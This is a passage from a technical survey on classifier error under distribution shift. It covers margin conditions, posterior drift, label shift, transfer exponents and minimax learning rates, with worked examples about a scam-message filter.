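Margin bounds fail here because they limit how much a prediction or a Bayes label can change, and neither has changed. The filter was wrong about job offers from the beginning. Only the density ratio limits the increase in error. It is 50 for job offers, and the error grows by exactly that factor. If the source had contained no job offers, the filter could have had 100% accuracy on the source and still fallen to 50% on the target, and the density ratio would have had no finite bound B.

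Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Beyond Discrepancy*, study when source data can rule out such failures. They assume clear margins, meaning that inputs with different Bayes labels lie at least a fixed distance apart and the best label's probability exceeds every other label's by a fixed amount. The learner chooses one of several representations of the inputs, then labels a new input by its nearest neighbours in that representation. In their example, the data lie in a plane and the learner may use either the horizontal or the vertical coordinate, one of which works on both source and target.

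If the wrong coordinate causes errors on the source data, those data are enough to reject it. If both coordinates separate the source labels perfectly, unlabelled target data may help, because the wrong coordinate may put target points far from all source points. But both coordinates may also place the target points close to source points while implying opposite labels for them. The learner then needs some labelled target data, no matter how large the source sample is or how wide its margins are.

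For scam messages, the two coordinates could be "contains a link" and "comes from an unknown sender". If every scam in the source has both properties and every genuine message has neither, a filter based on either property alone is perfect on the source. If the target contains genuine newsletters with links from known senders and link-free scams from unknown senders, the link filter gets all of these wrong and the sender filter gets them all right, although both have the same accuracy and margins on the source.

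Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that source data suffice in general only if every representation that preserves the best possible source accuracy and keeps the labels apart also relates the two distributions correctly. Whether this holds depends on which features the data rule out, and a margin exponent does not measure that. When the requirement holds, a classifier can succeed even on a target that shares no inputs with the source, where density ratios give no guarantee.

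### When the label probabilities drift

Suppose that posterior drift changes η by at most Δ at every input, and consider the source Bayes classifier, which predicts 1 when η_P(x) ≥ 1/2. The earlier bound of Audibert and Tsybakov for classifiers based on an estimate of η applies here, with η_P as the estimate and η_Q as the truth. The source and target Bayes classifiers disagree only where η_Q(x) is within Δ of 1/2, at a cost of at most 2Δ each time. If the target satisfies the Tsybakov condition, then

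excess error of the source Bayes classifier on Q ≤ 2C·Δ^(1+α).

This bound does not depend on the source's input frequencies, so it also holds when input frequencies differ between source and target, provided that |η_P − η_Q| ≤ Δ on the target's inputs.

For α = 1, doubling the drift quadruples the bound. Let the target be uniform with η_Q(x) = 1/2 + x/2, and let η_P be higher by 0.05 (but never above 1). The source Bayes classifier then switches at x = −0.1 instead of 0, so it disagrees with the target's on 5% of inputs and has an excess error of 0.25 points. The bound is 1 point, four times the actual excess error, because it includes possible disagreements on both sides of the boundary and uses the maximum excess error for each.

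When the input frequencies stay fixed, one can also assume the condition for the source, because η_P too is within Δ of 1/2 wherever the classifiers disagree. The source condition must count ties, which are inputs where η_P is exactly 1/2. If η_P is 1/2 everywhere and η_Q is 0.45, the source Bayes classifier predicts 1 for every input and has an excess error of 10 percentage points on the target. A source condition that ignored ties would wrongly imply that the excess error is zero.

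If only the average drift is known, the excess error of the source Bayes classifier is at most 2·E|η_P(X) − η_Q(X)|. This bound doesn't require a margin condition. Suppose the label probability of parcel notices, which make up 0.2 of inputs, falls from 0.6 to 0.4 and nothing else changes. The average drift is then 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so the bound is 8 points. The source Bayes classifier still flags every parcel notice, and its actual excess error is 4 points.

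A trained classifier h usually differs a little from the source Bayes classifier. Let ε be its excess error on the source and D the probability that the two disagree, and keep the input frequencies fixed. Where they disagree, drift can raise the cost from |2η_P(x) − 1| by at most 2Δ. Adding the disagreements between the two Bayes classifiers gives

excess error of h on Q ≤ ε + 2Δ·D + 2C·Δ^(1+α).

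The disagreement inequality limits D in terms of ε. With C = 2, α = 1, ε = 1% and Δ = 0.05, D is at most 14%, and the full bound is 3.4 points. Without any margin condition, the available bound is ε + 2Δ, or 11 points.

**Label noise.** Drift can lower accuracy without causing any excess error. Suppose η_P is either 0.1 or 0.9, and careless labelling then flips one label in eight at random, which changes these values to 0.2 and 0.8. The noise rate rises from 10% to 20% everywhere, so the Bayes classifier's accuracy falls from 90% to 80%. The classifier is still the best possible rule, so its excess error stays at zero.

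More generally, flipping a share ρ < 1/2 of labels at random multiplies every noise margin by 1 − 2ρ. The Bayes classifier and the margin exponent stay the same, while C is multiplied by (1 − 2ρ)^(−α). The excess error of every other classifier is multiplied by 1 − 2ρ, but those that did better than chance become less accurate. Drift of at most Δ can change Bayes accuracy by up to Δ, and this bound does not improve to Δ^(1+α) for any margin exponent α.

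**Large drift on the same side of 1/2.** Cai and Wei allow η to change by a large amount, as long as η_P and η_Q always favour the same label. They also require the source to be informative wherever the target is, in the sense that

|η_P(x) − 1/2| ≥ c·|η_Q(x) − 1/2|^γ

for some positive c and γ. If γ = 1 and the input frequencies are the same, each mistake costs at most 1/c times as much on the target as on the source, so excess error grows by at most that factor. A larger γ permits source labels that are much noisier near the boundary.

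If the source and target have the same input frequencies and the target satisfies the margin condition with exponent α, the inequality also implies that the source satisfies it with exponent α/γ. This is because the target's noise margin is at most (t/c)^(1/γ) wherever the source's is at most t. For γ = 2, a target with α = 1 guarantees only α = 1/2 for the source. A margin condition on the source does not imply one on the target, because the inequality sets no lower limit on the target's noise margins.

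*Reweighting for Transfer Classification* (2026) uses the same inequality only where source and target favour the same label, to bound the probability of small margins under a mixture of the two distributions. Cai and Wei make the much stronger assumption that source and target favour the same label everywhere. This excludes the parcel notices whose label probability falls from 0.6 to 0.4, a drift of only 0.2, because the favoured label changes.

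### When the decision boundary moves

*Transfer Learning for Classification under Decision Rule Drift* models how the decision boundary moves rather than how η changes. It assumes that a simple transformation, such as a translation or a rotation, maps the region where the source Bayes classifier predicts 1 to the corresponding target region, to within a distance δ. For example, a clinic that treats patients above a certain blood pressure may need a different cutoff for a new population.

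The paper gives the source and the target separate margin exponents because neither determines the other. The transformation describes where the boundary lies, but the exponent depends on how η behaves near it. For example, the source and target can both have their boundary at x = 0 while η_P jumps from 0 to 1 there and the cubic η_Q is flat. With uniform inputs, the source then has α = ∞ and the target has α = 1/3.

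The paper uses a variant of the geometric noise condition to control the effect of a misplaced boundary. This condition requires the average of |2η_Q(X) − 1| over inputs within distance r of the target boundary to be at most a constant times r^g, for some exponent g. A classifier whose boundary is off by at most δ makes mistakes only within δ of the true boundary, so its excess error is at most of order δ^g.

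This kind of shift reduces accuracy more when η is steep, whereas a small change in η reduces it less. The table shows both effects for a uniform target with η_Q(x) = 1/2 + sign(x)·|x|^k/2. In the third column, η_P exceeds η_Q by 0.05 (again capped at 1). In the last column, the source boundary is 0.1 away from the target boundary.

| η_Q at the boundary | α | Excess error if η differs by 0.05 | Excess error if the boundary is off by 0.1 |
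|---|---|---|---|
| flat (k = 3) | 1/3 | 0.58% | 0.001% |
| straight line (k = 1) | 1 | 0.25% | 0.25% |
| vertical tangent (k = 1/2) | 2 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| jump | ∞ | 0% | 5% |

When η jumps at the boundary, a uniform change of 0.05 in η leaves the Bayes classifier unchanged. If the boundary moves, however, every input between the old boundary and the new one has a certain label, and the old classifier gets it wrong. A large margin exponent therefore protects against small changes in label probability but not against a moving boundary. The column that applies depends on the cause of the shift. Unreliable labelling is closer to a small change in label probability, and a changed cutoff or a rotated camera is closer to a moving boundary.

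The method in *Transfer Learning for Classification under Decision Rule Drift* first trains a classifier on the source data. It then uses half of the labelled target data to find the translation or rotation that gives the classifier the fewest errors. To protect against a wrongly chosen transformation, it compares the source classifier, the transformed one and one trained only on target data, and keeps whichever does best on the other half.

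In simulations, mostly with 2,000 source and 400 target examples, the method had lower error than its competitors in most settings. Its advantage was largest when the boundary was curved, the inputs had many dimensions, or source data greatly outnumbered target data. Two of the three main designs satisfied the assumed transformation exactly, which favours the method. The term of order δ^g remains in the error bound however much data the learner collects, unless the classifier trained only on the target does better.

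### When the target contains inputs that the source lacks

Many general bounds add up the effects of changed inputs and changed labels. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2025) examines a standard one. In this bound, the target error is at most the source error plus a distance between the input distributions plus an average difference between the two labelling rules. The last term has no definite value if the target contains inputs that never occur in the source, because any value of η_P at those inputs is consistent with the source. The assumption that |η_P − η_Q| ≤ Δ has the same problem.

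Their solution is to compare label distributions at paired inputs, using a coupling chosen mainly to keep the paired inputs close together. For a classifier h with two labels, the idea extends the earlier bound for moving inputs:

|accuracy on Q − accuracy on P| ≤ P(h(X) ≠ h(X′)) + E|η_P(X) − η_Q(X′)|.

Here X comes from the source and X′ from the target. The first term is the share of pairs with different predictions, which a margin bound on the model's scores can limit if the inputs in each pair are close. The second combines the drift in labels with the change in η between the two inputs. Both terms are defined even if the distributions share no inputs, and one can estimate them from labelled samples of both distributions. But the second term can be large even when the paired inputs are close. For the filter trained without job offers, each offer would have to be paired with some other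 message, and the two may not have similar label probabilities.

### Changed class frequencies and shifted thresholds

Under label shift, the frequency of each label changes, but the distribution of inputs within each label stays the same. For example, a scam wave may make all kinds of scam more common without changing what scams look like. Maity, Sun and Banerjee (2020), in *Minimax Optimal Approaches to the Label Shift Problem*, give the example of an epidemic, in which more people are ill but the illness causes the same symptoms.

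The accuracy of a fixed classifier is then easy to predict. It is the accuracy on scams times the share of scams, plus the accuracy on genuine messages times their share. Both class accuracies stay the same, so

change in accuracy = (change in the share of scams) × (accuracy on scams − accuracy on genuine messages).

No margin condition is necessary for a filter to stay accurate under label shift. If the filter is equally accurate on both classes, its accuracy stays the same under any label shift. Otherwise, its accuracy never falls below the lower of the two class accuracies.

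The best classifier usually does change. Let π_P and π_Q be the shares of label 1, and let g₁ and g₀ be the densities of inputs with label 1 and label 0. Maity and colleagues write the label probability in the source as

η_P(x) = π_P·g₁(x) / (π_P·g₁(x) + (1 − π_P)·g₀(x)),

and η_Q in the same way with π_Q. Dividing η by 1 − η gives the odds of label 1 at x, which are the overall odds π/(1 − π) times g₁(x)/g₀(x). If the shift multiplies the overall odds by r, it therefore multiplies the odds at every input by r:

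η_Q/(1 − η_Q) = r·η_P/(1 − η_P).

The target Bayes classifier predicts 1 when η_Q ≥ 1/2, or equivalently when η_P ≥ 1/(1 + r). If the odds triple (r = 3), as when scams go from 25% to 50% of messages, the boundary moves from η_P = 1/2 to η_P = 1/4.

Suppose that in the source, 21% of messages are certain to be scams, 69% are certain to be genuine, and 10% are prize notifications, which are scams with probability η_P = 0.4. Scams make up 25% of all messages. The source Bayes classifier passes the notifications and is right 96% of the time. After the odds of a scam triple, notifications make up 12% of messages and have η_Q = 2/3. The old classifier is now right 92% of the time, while one that flags the notifications is right 96% of the time. The source satisfies Massart's condition because |η_P − 1/2| is always at least 0.1, but the old classifier's excess error still rises from 0 to 4 percentage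 points.

The relevant inputs are those with η_P between 1/4 and 1/2, where the two Bayes classifiers disagree. *Class-Weighted Classification* (Xu, Dan and colleagues, 2020) studies classification in which the loss from a mistake on label i is multiplied by a weight q_i, but its bound also applies to this problem. If q_i is the frequency of label i in the target divided by its frequency in the source, the weighted source error equals the target error. In the example, q₁ = 2 and q₀ = 2/3.

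The best threshold for η_P is then q₀/(q₀ + q₁), which again equals 1/4. Xu and colleagues show that a classifier with the best threshold for another set of weights has a weighted excess error of at most

(q₀ + q₁) · (distance between the two thresholds) · P(η_P(X) lies between the two thresholds).

For the prize notifications, this is (8/3) × (1/4) × 10%, or 6.7 points, compared with the actual loss of 4 points. More source data does not reduce this loss, because the loss comes from using the wrong threshold and not from a poor estimate of η_P.

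The Tsybakov condition at 1/2 does not limit how many inputs lie near 1/4. If the notifications had η_P = 1/4, they would be far from the boundary in the source and exact ties in the target. Xu and colleagues therefore define a shifted margin condition around the relevant threshold θ:

P(|η_P(X) − θ| ≤ t) ≤ C·t^α for every t > 0.

This version counts inputs exactly at the threshold. They point out that it is harder to interpret than the usual condition. The label of an input with η_P near 1/2 is hard to predict, whereas an input with η_P = 1/4 is usually genuine and becomes hard to classify only when the label frequencies or the costs change.

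If the source satisfies the shifted condition at θ = 1/4, the target satisfies the ordinary margin condition with the same exponent. When the odds triple in this way, |η_P − 1/4| is at most 1.5 times |η_Q − 1/2|, and no message becomes more than twice as common, so the new constant is at most 2·(1.5)^α·C.

The condition also limits the damage from moving the threshold by slightly the wrong amount. If a classifier uses a threshold at distance δ from θ, every input between the two is within δ of θ, so the bound above becomes

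excess error on Q ≤ (q₀ + q₁)·C·δ^(1+α).

Suppose that C = 2 and α = 1, and that an engineer believes the odds have grown 2.5-fold when they have tripled. The engineer sets the threshold at 0.286 instead of 0.25, which adds at most 0.7 percentage points of excess error. With no correction, the threshold would stay at 0.5 and the same bound would be 33 percentage points. The bound also holds when the threshold is right but η_P is estimated only to within δ everywhere, by the flip argument with η_P − θ as the score.

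An engineer can estimate the new class frequencies without target labels by comparing a classifier's outputs on source and target data, a method that Maity and colleagues analyse. In the example, the old filter flags 84% of scams and no genuine messages. If it flags 42% of target messages, scams must make up 0.42/0.84 = 50% of target messages. The method works for any classifier that flags the two classes at different rates, provided scams still look the same. If scammers have also changed their texts, the estimate may be badly wrong.

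*Importance Weighting Correction of Regularized Least-Squares for Target Shift* (2022) corrects for label shift during training by weighting each source example according to its label. Under the Tsybakov condition, its bound on classification error depends on the size of the shift only through moments of these weights. With two labels there are only two weights, so they are bounded whenever both labels occur in the source. Error is therefore easier to bound under label shift than under a general covariate shift, where the ratio of target to source input density can grow without limit near the decision boundary.

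If nobody can estimate the new class frequencies, one can train for the worst case over a range of class weights. Xu and colleagues tried this on Covertype, a dataset with seven classes. Under label shift, the error on the worst class is the highest error that any change in class frequencies can cause. Ordinary training gave an error of 51.1% on the worst class and 32.8% overall at the original frequencies. Their basic method lowered the worst-class error to 50.4% and raised the overall error to 33.8%. A version that lets the limits on the weights differ between classes lowered the worst-class error to 49.1%, 2 points below ordinary training, but raised the overall error to 39.8%, 7 points above it.

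## How fast a classifier learned on one distribution becomes accurate on another

The bounds above depend on a classifier's source excess error. Results in learning theory describe how fast that error falls as the number n of labelled examples grows, and it falls faster when the margin exponent is larger. A rate such as n^(−1/2) means the expected excess error is at most a constant times n^(−1/2) for every distribution satisfying the stated assumptions. A rate is minimax if no learner can guarantee a faster one for all those distributions.

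### One distribution

Audibert and Tsybakov study plug-in classifiers, which estimate η from the examples and predict 1 where the estimate is at least 1/2. They make three assumptions:

- The distribution satisfies the Tsybakov condition with exponent α.
- η has smoothness β. For β ≤ 1, this means that η changes by at most a constant times r^β over a distance r. For larger β, the same limit applies to the gap between η and its Taylor polynomial.
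- The input density lies between two positive constants wherever inputs occur, and the region where they occur has no infinitely thin spikes. This is the strong density assumption.

Suppose a learner estimates η(x) by averaging the labels within distance r of x, where x has d dimensions. About n·r^d examples lie that close, so the random error is about 1/√(n·r^d). The average also has a bias of up to about r^β, because η differs slightly at the neighbouring inputs. (For β > 1, the learner has to fit a polynomial instead of an average.) The two errors are equal at r = n^(−1/(2β+d)), which gives a typical error of

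u = n^(−β/(2β+d)).

Much larger errors are rare. Audibert and Tsybakov prove that the estimate misses η(x) by δ or more with probability at most C₁·exp(−C₂·(δ/u)²).

The proof then sorts inputs into slices by noise margin. The first slice contains inputs with nonzero margins up to u, and slice j contains those with margins between 2^(j−1)·u and 2^j·u. A plug-in classifier can disagree with the Bayes classifier at x only if its estimate of η(x) is off by at least the noise margin at x.

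In the first slice, the proof allows every prediction to be wrong, which by the earlier argument adds at most 2C·u^(1+α) to the excess error. In slice j, the mass is at most C·(2^j·u)^α, a mistake costs at most 2·2^j·u, and the chance of a large enough estimation error is at most C₁·exp(−C₂·4^(j−1)). The product is

2C·C₁·u^(1+α) · 2^(j(1+α)) · exp(−C₂·4^(j−1)).

Higher slices have more mass and costlier mistakes, but the exponential factor soon outweighs both. With α = 1 and C₂ = 1, the last two factors multiply to 1.47 for j = 1, 0.29 for j = 2 and 0.000007 for j = 3. The sum over all slices is therefore a constant times u^(1+α), and

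expected excess error ≤ constant · n^(−β(1+α)/(2β+d)).

The slices are necessary to get the exact rate. Bounding the largest estimation error over all inputs and applying the earlier Δ^(1+α) bound adds a logarithmic factor. Using the root-mean-square error instead gives a slower power of n, for example n^(−1/3) rather than n^(−1/2) when β = 1, d = 2 and α = 1.

### Fast and super-fast rates

A rate is fast if it beats n^(−1/2), which here requires αβ > d/2, and super-fast if it beats n^(−1), which requires (α − 1)β > d. (Audibert and Tsybakov give the second condition as αβ > d, but α = 2 and β = d = 1 satisfy that and give a rate of exactly n^(−1).) The theorem refutes two earlier conjectures, that no rate could beat n^(−1) and that plug-in classifiers generally learn more slowly than methods that minimise the number of training errors.

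Super-fast rates need unusual distributions. As shown earlier, α is limited when a smooth η crosses 1/2 where data are plentiful, and this limit keeps the exponent of n below 1. Audibert and Tsybakov's example of a super-fast rate uses the η described earlier that touches 1/2 without crossing it.

Even fast rates are hard to obtain in many dimensions. If η is Lipschitz and crosses 1/2 where data are plentiful, then β = 1 and α ≤ 1, so the exponent is at most 2/(2 + d), which exceeds 1/2 only when d = 1. The table shows how many times more labels a learner needs to divide the bound by 10 when β = 1.

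| Input dimensions | No margin condition (α = 0) | α = 1, strong density | α = 1, no strong density |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 32 | 100 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 100 | 320 |
| 10 | 1 trillion | 1 million | 3.2 million |

The last column uses the rate n^(−β(1+α)/((2+α)β+d)), which Audibert and Tsybakov prove without the strong density assumption. Without that assumption, learning is slower and super-fast rates are impossible, because the estimate of η can be poor wherever inputs are rare, and many rare inputs can together have substantial probability. Their procedure was computationally impractical, but Kpotufe and Martinet later showed that a k-nearest-neighbour classifier, which takes a majority vote among the k closest examples, reaches the same rate when β < d.

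Under Massart's condition, η stays at least t₀ away from 1/2. If η also has any positive smoothness and the strong density assumption holds, the excess error can fall exponentially in the sample size n. An estimate within t₀ of η gives the right prediction, so the learner can average over a fixed radius instead of shrinking it as n grows. The Boltzmann margin condition gives near-exponential rates.

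Both upper bounds have matching lower bounds, although under strong density the lower bound covers only the case αβ ≤ d. Where these lower bounds apply, no learner can improve the powers of n without further assumptions.

### What source labels are worth under covariate shift

Suppose now that a learner has n_P labelled examples from the source and n_Q from the target, and that η is the same in both. A source label helps to classify a target input x only if the labelled input is close to x. Kpotufe and Martinet therefore compare the mass that source and target place on small balls. The pair has transfer exponent γ if, for some c > 0,

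P(ball of radius r around x) ≥ c · (r/R)^γ · Q(the same ball)

for almost every target input x and every r up to R, the diameter of the input space. The smallest γ that works gives the strongest result.

If the density ratio is at most B, then γ = 0 and c = 1/B. If the source is uniform on a cube and the target lies on a flat slice through it, a ball of radius r centred on the slice has mass of order r³ under the source and r² under the target, so γ = 1. Swapping source and target gives γ = ∞, because small balls around most points of the cube don't meet the slice. The exponent therefore depends on the direction of transfer, whereas total variation is symmetric.

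With Kpotufe and Martinet's α (smoothness) and β (margin exponent) exchanged to match the notation above, their theorem for a target that satisfies a form of the strong density assumption, with β ≤ 1, is

expected excess error on Q ≤ constant · (n_P^((2β+d)/(2β+d+γ)) + n_Q)^(−β(1+α)/(2β+d)).

With no source data, this rate is Audibert and Tsybakov's. The first term in the brackets is, up to a constant, the number of target labels that would be as useful as the n_P source labels.

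The earlier balance of errors explains the formula. About n_P·r^(d+γ) source examples lie within distance r of a target input, whereas a target sample of the same size would have about n_P·r^d examples there. A transfer exponent of γ therefore slows learning from the source as much as adding γ dimensions would.

When β = 1, d = 2, α = 1 and γ = 1, which can describe a flat slice through a cube, 10,000 source labels are worth 10,000^(4/5) ≈ 1,600 target labels. The bound is inversely proportional to the square root of the total, with source labels converted to target labels in this way. Another 10,000 source labels would lower the bound by 24%, while 10,000 target labels would lower it by 63%. The next table changes only γ.

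| Example of source and target | γ | Value of 10,000 source labels, in target labels |
|---|---|---|
| Density ratio is bounded | 0 | 10,000 |
| Target is a flat slice of the source | 1 | 1,600 |
| Source density falls to zero at a target input like the squared distance from it | 2 | 460 |
| Some target inputs have no source inputs nearby | ∞ | 1 |

A nearest-neighbour vote over the pooled sample achieves the bound, and in this example k is proportional to the square root of the bracketed total. General bounds based on a distance between distributions often include an error term that more source data cannot remove. In the slice example, one commonly used distance is at least 1/2, even though source data alone can bring the excess error to zero.

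The margin condition applies to the target because the proof measures excess error under the target distribution, and so requires a bound on the target mass with a small noise margin. The source affects only the number of labels near each target input, which γ describes. In the earlier example with η(x) = 1/2 + x/2, a source density proportional to x² and a uniform target, the source has α = 3 and the target has α = 1. Here β = d = 1 and γ = 2, so the theorem gives a rate of n_P^(−2/5) for source data alone. Using the source's α = 3 instead would give n_P^(−4/5), which the target condition does not support.

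Kpotufe and Martinet prove a lower bound with the same powers of n_P and n_Q, again for αβ ≤ d under strong density. It holds even for a learner that knows both input distributions exactly, so even unlimited unlabelled data would not improve these powers. The proof constructs many problems that share the same input distributions. The problems differ in whether η is slightly above or slightly below 1/2 in each of many small regions. Knowing where inputs fall does not reveal which label is more likely in each region, and the available labels are too few and too noisy to determine it. This is consistent with Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri's example, where unlabelled target data could rule out a misleading coordinate, because they assumed that one of a few representations worked, whereas Kpotufe and Martinet assume only smoothness.

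The transfer exponent γ can also be too pessimistic. *Harnessing the Power of Vicinity-Informed Analysis for Classification under Covariate Shift* gives an example in which the source is uniform on the interval from −7/8 to 7/8, the target is uniform from −1 to 1, and η(x) = 1/2 + x/2. Here γ = ∞ because the target extends slightly beyond the source. But the Bayes label is 1 both at x = 0.95 and at its nearest source neighbours. For each target input, the paper's measure counts the source mass around any point close enough that the smoothness of η guarantees the same Bayes label. Using the same nearest-neighbour method, the paper proves a rate of n_P^(−1/2) for this example, up to a logarithmic factor.

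The paper describes its bound as always at least as fast as earlier ones, but the comparison is with versions that do not assume strong density. If source and target are both uniform on the same interval, Kpotufe and Martinet's theorem gives a rate of n_P^(−2/3), which is faster than the newer bound's n_P^(−1/2).

### Requesting target labels only where they help

Without knowing γ, one cannot calculate how many target labels to request. Kpotufe and Martinet address this by extending a procedure of Berlind and Urner. The learner starts with a selected set containing the labelled source examples and a separate pool of n_Q unlabelled target inputs. For a given k, it looks at the 2k nearest neighbours of each target input. If at least k of them are already in the selected set, it leaves that input unlabelled. Otherwise it adds the input to the set and requests its label.

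The learner does this for a range of values of k at once, then classifies each new input with a value of k suited to its location. The method does not need α, β, γ or d as inputs. It matches the best rate for n_P source and n_Q target labels up to logarithmic factors, although it may request far fewer than n_Q target labels. The proof also assumes that balls in the input space have limited complexity and that the target distribution does not concentrate too much mass in small balls.

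With high probability, the method requests no target labels when n_P^(d/(d+γ)) is at least a constant times n_Q. For d = 2, γ = 1 and 10,000 source labels, n_P^(d/(d+γ)) is about 460. By the earlier formula, target labels begin to matter only at about 1,600, so with a pool between those sizes, the learner may request labels that barely improve the classifier. Kpotufe and Martinet leave open whether a learner could avoid this without knowing α and β.

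### Source labels that are noisier or cleaner

Cai and Wei derive the corresponding rate for posterior drift. They assume, as described earlier, that source and target always favour the same label and that the source's noise margin is at least a constant times the target's raised to some power. Write λ for that power, which they call γ, to distinguish it from the transfer exponent. They also assume that the target satisfies the margin condition with ties counted, that η_Q has smoothness β ≤ 1, and that both input densities satisfy the strong density assumption on the same region. The minimax rate for αβ ≤ d is then

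(n_P^((2β+d)/(2λβ+d)) + n_Q)^(−β(1+α)/(2β+d)).

Near a target input with a small noise margin m, source labels have a margin of about m^λ, so identifying the majority label takes about m^(−2λ) of them. If λ = 2 and m = 0.1, the learner needs about 10,000 nearby source labels to match 100 nearby target labels.

If β = 1 and d = 2, then 10,000 source labels are as useful as about 460 target labels when λ = 2, as 10,000 when λ = 1, and as about 215,000 when λ = 1/2. Source labels can be more useful than target labels when they are less noisy near the boundary, as when experts label the source and casual workers label the target.

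A nearest-neighbour vote achieves this rate if it weights source and target examples differently, but the right weights depend on β and λ. Cai and Wei's adaptive version doesn't require either value. It adds neighbours one at a time and stops when the weighted majority is too large to be plausibly due to chance. Its rate is slower by only a logarithmic factor.

Cai and Wei do not require η_P to be smooth. Liu, Li and Shang (2020), in *A Computationally Efficient Classification Algorithm in Posterior Drift Model*, assume both label probabilities are smooth. They find that the form of the best rate depends on how the two degrees of smoothness compare, and they propose a nearest-neighbour method that achieves this rate up to a logarithmic factor.

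In these theorems, the target excess error goes to zero as the number of source labels grows, because the source and target Bayes classifiers agree.

### When more source data stops helping

*Reweighting for Transfer Classification* studies learners that train on a weighted mixture of source and target samples, and it allows the more likely label at an input to differ between the two distributions. In each distribution, the sign of the input density times 2η − 1 gives the more likely label, and the mixture's value for this product is the weighted average of the two. If the product at some input is 0.2 for the target and −0.3 for the source, the two cancel when the source has 40% of the weight. With more weight on the source, even a learner that learns the mixture perfectly predicts the wrong label for the target at that input.

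With slightly less weight on the source, the right label is still more likely under the mixture, but a mistake adds almost no excess error on the mixture used for training and a lot on the target. The paper's first theorem gives the exact maximum excess error on the target for a given excess error on the mixture, when both are measured with hinge loss, a standard training loss for support vector machines. The theorem shows how this relation changes with the weight, whereas earlier comparisons treated it as a fixed property of the source and target.

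The paper then considers linear decision boundaries in a fixed number of dimensions, where the source's boundary may be rotated relative to the target's. Let s be the strength of the source's signal in the target's direction, and let the tilt τ limit the part of the signal that points elsewhere. Within stated ranges of s and τ, the minimax rate for classification error is

1 / (n_Q + s²/(1/n_P + τ²)).

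More source data reduces 1/n_P but not τ², because even a learner that knew the source distribution perfectly might not know which way the target's boundary is rotated. The source is therefore never worth more than about s²/τ² target labels. With s = 0.5 and τ = 0.05, the limit is 100 labels. A source sample of 400 is worth 50 target labels, and one of 40,000 is worth 99.

A support vector machine can come within a logarithmic factor of this rate even when s and τ are unknown. The method trains a classifier using source data, checks its decisions on separate target data, and uses target data alone if the check fails. Under the same assumptions about the target, this keeps the method within a logarithmic factor of the rate achievable with target data alone, even if the source is completely unrelated.

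Reweighting cannot use every informative source. If source labels are systematically reversed, a learner can flip them back. A Gaussian support vector machine that keeps the original labels and uses only nonnegative weights cannot do this when every observed label is opposite to the target's Bayes label. This event is rare, but when the target sample is at most half the size of the source sample, it makes the support vector machine's best guaranteed error exponentially larger than that of an unrestricted learner.

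### Optimal learning from a limited set of classifiers

The rates so far depend on the smoothness of η. Another approach assumes that the Bayes classifier belongs to a known set, such as all linear classifiers. The VC dimension v measures the set's complexity. It is the largest number of inputs that classifiers in the set can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers in ten dimensions, v is 11.

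Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Optimal Learning under Tsybakov Noise*, find the best rate for one distribution in this setting. They write the margin exponent in the a notation from the earlier table. In terms of α, their theorem states that, for large enough n, some learner has excess error at most

constant · ((v + log(1/δ))/n)^((1+α)/(2+α))

with probability at least 1 − δ. This matches a known lower bound. The earlier upper bound, for the method that picks the classifier with the fewest training errors, multiplied v by log(n/v), and whether any learner could remove the logarithm had been open for two decades. With v = 10, n = 10,000 and α = 1, removing it makes the bound about 4.6 times smaller, if one ignores the other constants and the δ term.

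The new algorithm divides the inputs into regions with roughly similar noise levels, so that something close to Massart's condition holds in each. It then chooses one classifier from the set, requiring it to meet a separate error limit in every region. Hanneke and colleagues find it surprising that choosing from the set is enough, because without label noise the best rate sometimes requires a classifier outside the set.

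For α = 1, the rate is n^(−2/3) in any number of dimensions, provided v is fixed, compared with n^(−1/6) for a Lipschitz η in ten dimensions. The improvement comes from a much stronger assumption than smoothness, for example that the Bayes classifier is linear. The earlier density-ratio bound extends the result to covariate shift.

### Noiseless labels and the distance margin

*Minimax learning rates for estimating binary classifiers under margin conditions* (García and Petersen, 2025) studies problems where the input determines the label, so the Tsybakov condition holds with α = ∞. This does not make learning exponentially fast, because the learner still has to find the boundary, and Audibert and Tsybakov's result requires η to be smooth, whereas here η jumps at the boundary.

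García and Petersen instead assume a margin condition on distance, in which an input falls within r of the boundary with probability at most a constant times r^g. They also assume that the boundary is the graph of a function of d − 1 coordinates. They prove lower bounds on the excess error for three kinds of function, each with a different limit on how quickly the error can fall. The table gives these limits for d = 10, as the largest possible exponent p in a rate n^(−p).

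| Boundary function | g = 1 | g = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz | 0.10 | 0.53 |
| Convex and Lipschitz | 0.18 | 0.69 |
| Barron (limited high-frequency content) | 0.38 | 0.86 |

A large g means that few inputs lie near the boundary, so a classifier that misplaces the boundary slightly makes few errors. Earlier work on this condition had proved upper bounds for neural networks but had not shown that they were the best possible. The new lower bound matches the upper bound for Lipschitz boundaries up to logarithmic factors. For Barron boundaries, the known upper bound has p = g/(g + 2), or 0.33 and 0.83 in the two columns, and the gap between the upper and lower bounds disappears as d grows. García and Petersen exclude label noise because it could hide the effect of the boundary's shape.

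### Constants and models already trained

A rate describes how a bound changes with n but not how large it is. For a Lipschitz boundary in ten dimensions with g = 1, García and Petersen's explicit constant is 2^(−64), or about 5 × 10^(−20). Their theorem correctly limits the power of n, but with this constant the bound is too small to rule out any practical level of accuracy.

The exchange rate between source and target labels also depends on the constant c. Density ratios of at most 2 and at most 1,000 both give γ = 0 and differ only in c, so the formula equates 10,000 source labels with about 10,000 target labels in both cases. But when the bound is 1,000, those 10,000 source labels may provide only as many examples in some region of the target as 10 target labels would.

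The worst case over all smooth functions may also be unlike any real problem. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. With d = 3,072 and α = β = 1, halving the bound would take 2^1537 times as many labels. Neural networks learn to classify such photographs from tens of thousands of examples, so the problem must have structure that this calculation ignores. For instance, the photographs may occupy a region of much lower dimension, which would then be the relevant d.

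The theorems also concern particular learners, mostly nearest-neighbour votes, local polynomials and support vector machines, and most of the bounds are averages over random training samples. They do not apply to a single network that has already been trained. If such a network confidently mislabels fake job offers, its error stays the same even if another learner would correct the mistake at rate n^(−1/2). The relevant bounds for that network are the earlier ones on a fixed classifier, which require measurements of the network itself.

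## Measuring the mass near a decision boundary

An engineer can measure a trained model's score margins and distance margins without labels. Measuring score margins only requires running the model on a sample and counting. The result describes only the distribution the sample came from.

Distances to the decision boundary take more work to compute, except for linear classifiers. For a deep network, the usual method searches for the smallest change to an input that alters the prediction. The search may find only a larger change, so it tends to overestimate distances and undercount the inputs near the boundary.

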